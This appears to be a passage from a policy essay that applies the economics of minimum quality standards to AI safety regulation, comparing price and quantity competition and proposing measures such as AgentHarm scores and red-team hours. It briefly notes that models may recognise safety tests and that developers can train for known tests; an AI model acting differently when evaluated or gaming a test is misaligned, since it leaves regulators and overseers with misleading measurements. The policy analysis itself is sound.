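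Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, changed one assumption so that companies choose how much to produce and prices adjust until everything sells. In this model, a mildly demanding standard always makes society as a whole worse off.

A simple two-company model shows why the results differ. A customer gains *t* × quality − price from a purchase, where *t* varies evenly between 0 and 1 across customers, and the companies' only cost is that of quality. Let *k* be the laggard's quality divided by the leader's. The leader's extra revenue from one more unit of quality is:

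- 4(4 − 3*k* + 2*k*²) / (4 − *k*)³ under price competition;
- (2 − *k*)(8 − 2*k* + *k*²) / (4 − *k*)³ under quantity competition.

| Laggard's quality as a share of the leader's | Price competition | Quantity competition |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.256 | 0.251 |
| 50% | 0.280 | 0.254 |
| 75% | 0.335 | 0.257 |

As the laggard catches up, the leader has a much stronger reason to improve under price competition. Under quantity competition it has hardly any more reason to improve, though it doesn't get worse. The two kinds of competition differ more in how much society gains from the laggard's spending. If the cost of quality rises with its square, the first extra dollar that a standard makes the laggard spend creates about $3 of benefit under price competition, because prices fall and more people buy. Under quantity competition it creates only about $0.60, because prices respond less and much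 of the laggard's gain comes at the leader's expense.

AI doesn't fit either version exactly. Developers undercut each other's prices, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, but they also commit to computing capacity long in advance, which is closer to quantity competition. There are also more than two developers. Pezzino found that when three companies compete on quantity, a standard raises average quality but still lowers welfare if all three are domestic. Pezzino contrasted the rise in quality with earlier results for price competition.

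Ronnen's argument for the leader's response also depends on customers noticing quality and paying for it. Protection against a catastrophe mostly benefits people who aren't customers, so a leader may gain little by staying ahead on it. Those benefits to outsiders also strengthen the case for a standard, as Ronnen notes for safety products, because they could easily outweigh the loss in Valletti's model.

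Finally, these models assume that everyone obeys the standard, but a laggard that ignores it puts no pressure on the leader. *Minimum quality standard regulation* cites estimates that about 20% of American child care centres broke their rules and that 27% of California's nursing homes missed minimum staffing levels.

### What AI regulators could measure

The Clean Air Act and Top Runner both start from a quantity that regulators can measure the same way at every company, as even the Toxics Release Inventory did by requiring figures in pounds. Both base their targets on what other companies have achieved, so a laggard can't lower its target by rewriting its own policy. Officials also revisit the targets, either because the law requires it or as a routine practice. SB 53 instead enforces frameworks that developers write themselves, and its annual review considers only which developers and models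 the law covers.

Some AI safety practices could support a similar standard.

| Practice | Possible measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt disclosure | Days between a model's release and its safety report | A prompt report may be thin |
| Refusing malicious requests | Share of harmful tasks completed on a common test | Developers can train for a known test |
| Safe behaviour when working alone | Rate of harmful actions in simulated workplaces | Models may recognise the test |
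| Strength of safeguards | Hours that an expert team needs to get past them | Results depend on the team's skill |
| Security of model weights | Success rate of a standard simulated break-in | Publishing details could help attackers |

The published AgentHarm results show how such a standard might work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 8% of the malicious tasks, Meta's Muse Spark 26% and xAI's Grok 4.20 30%. Meta and xAI reported these figures separately, so a regulator would need one laboratory to test every model under the same conditions. A target of 8% would then require Meta and xAI to make large changes and Anthropic to make none.

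The American formula would work badly in such a small industry. With only five leading American developers, the "best five" would be all of them. The average of the three AgentHarm figures is 21%, more than twice the best figure. Top Runner's method suits a small group better, but it bases everyone's target on one company's result. APEC's *Household Appliances in Japan and the Philippines* warns that the best product isn't always a good guide to what is technically and economically feasible. Developers of open-weight models would probably ask for a separate category, because they can't rely on filters and monitoring. If regulators agreed, open-weight models might get the weakest standard, even though nobody can recall them after release.

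The timetable would also have to be much shorter. Meta almost eliminated Muse Spark's harmful actions on one test in about three months. A target set for three years later could be trivial to meet before it took effect, and an eight-year review would come too late. Regulators could write the formula into the rule and recalculate the target every few months. They would need to replace the tests often and keep some secret.

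A fixed limit on the share of dangerous questions a model answers may not keep risk constant. A model that answers 2% of dangerous biology questions becomes more dangerous as its knowledge improves, much as a larger electrical transformer wastes more energy while meeting the standard for its size. The limit would have to tighten as models become more capable.

Loss of control is the hardest case. Regulators can count harmful actions in a simulation, but they don't know how well those counts predict what a more capable model would do outside it. A small safety team working toward a numerical target could also spend less time on risks that aren't measured. Siderius and Nakagami raise a similar concern that a strong focus on appliances' energy use could take resources from other environmental improvements.

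California could begin by requiring large developers to run the same few tests and publish the scores, without setting a limit. The EPA can base a standard on the best-performing 12 percent of plants only when it knows the plants' emissions, and no regulator yet has comparable figures for the leading AI models.
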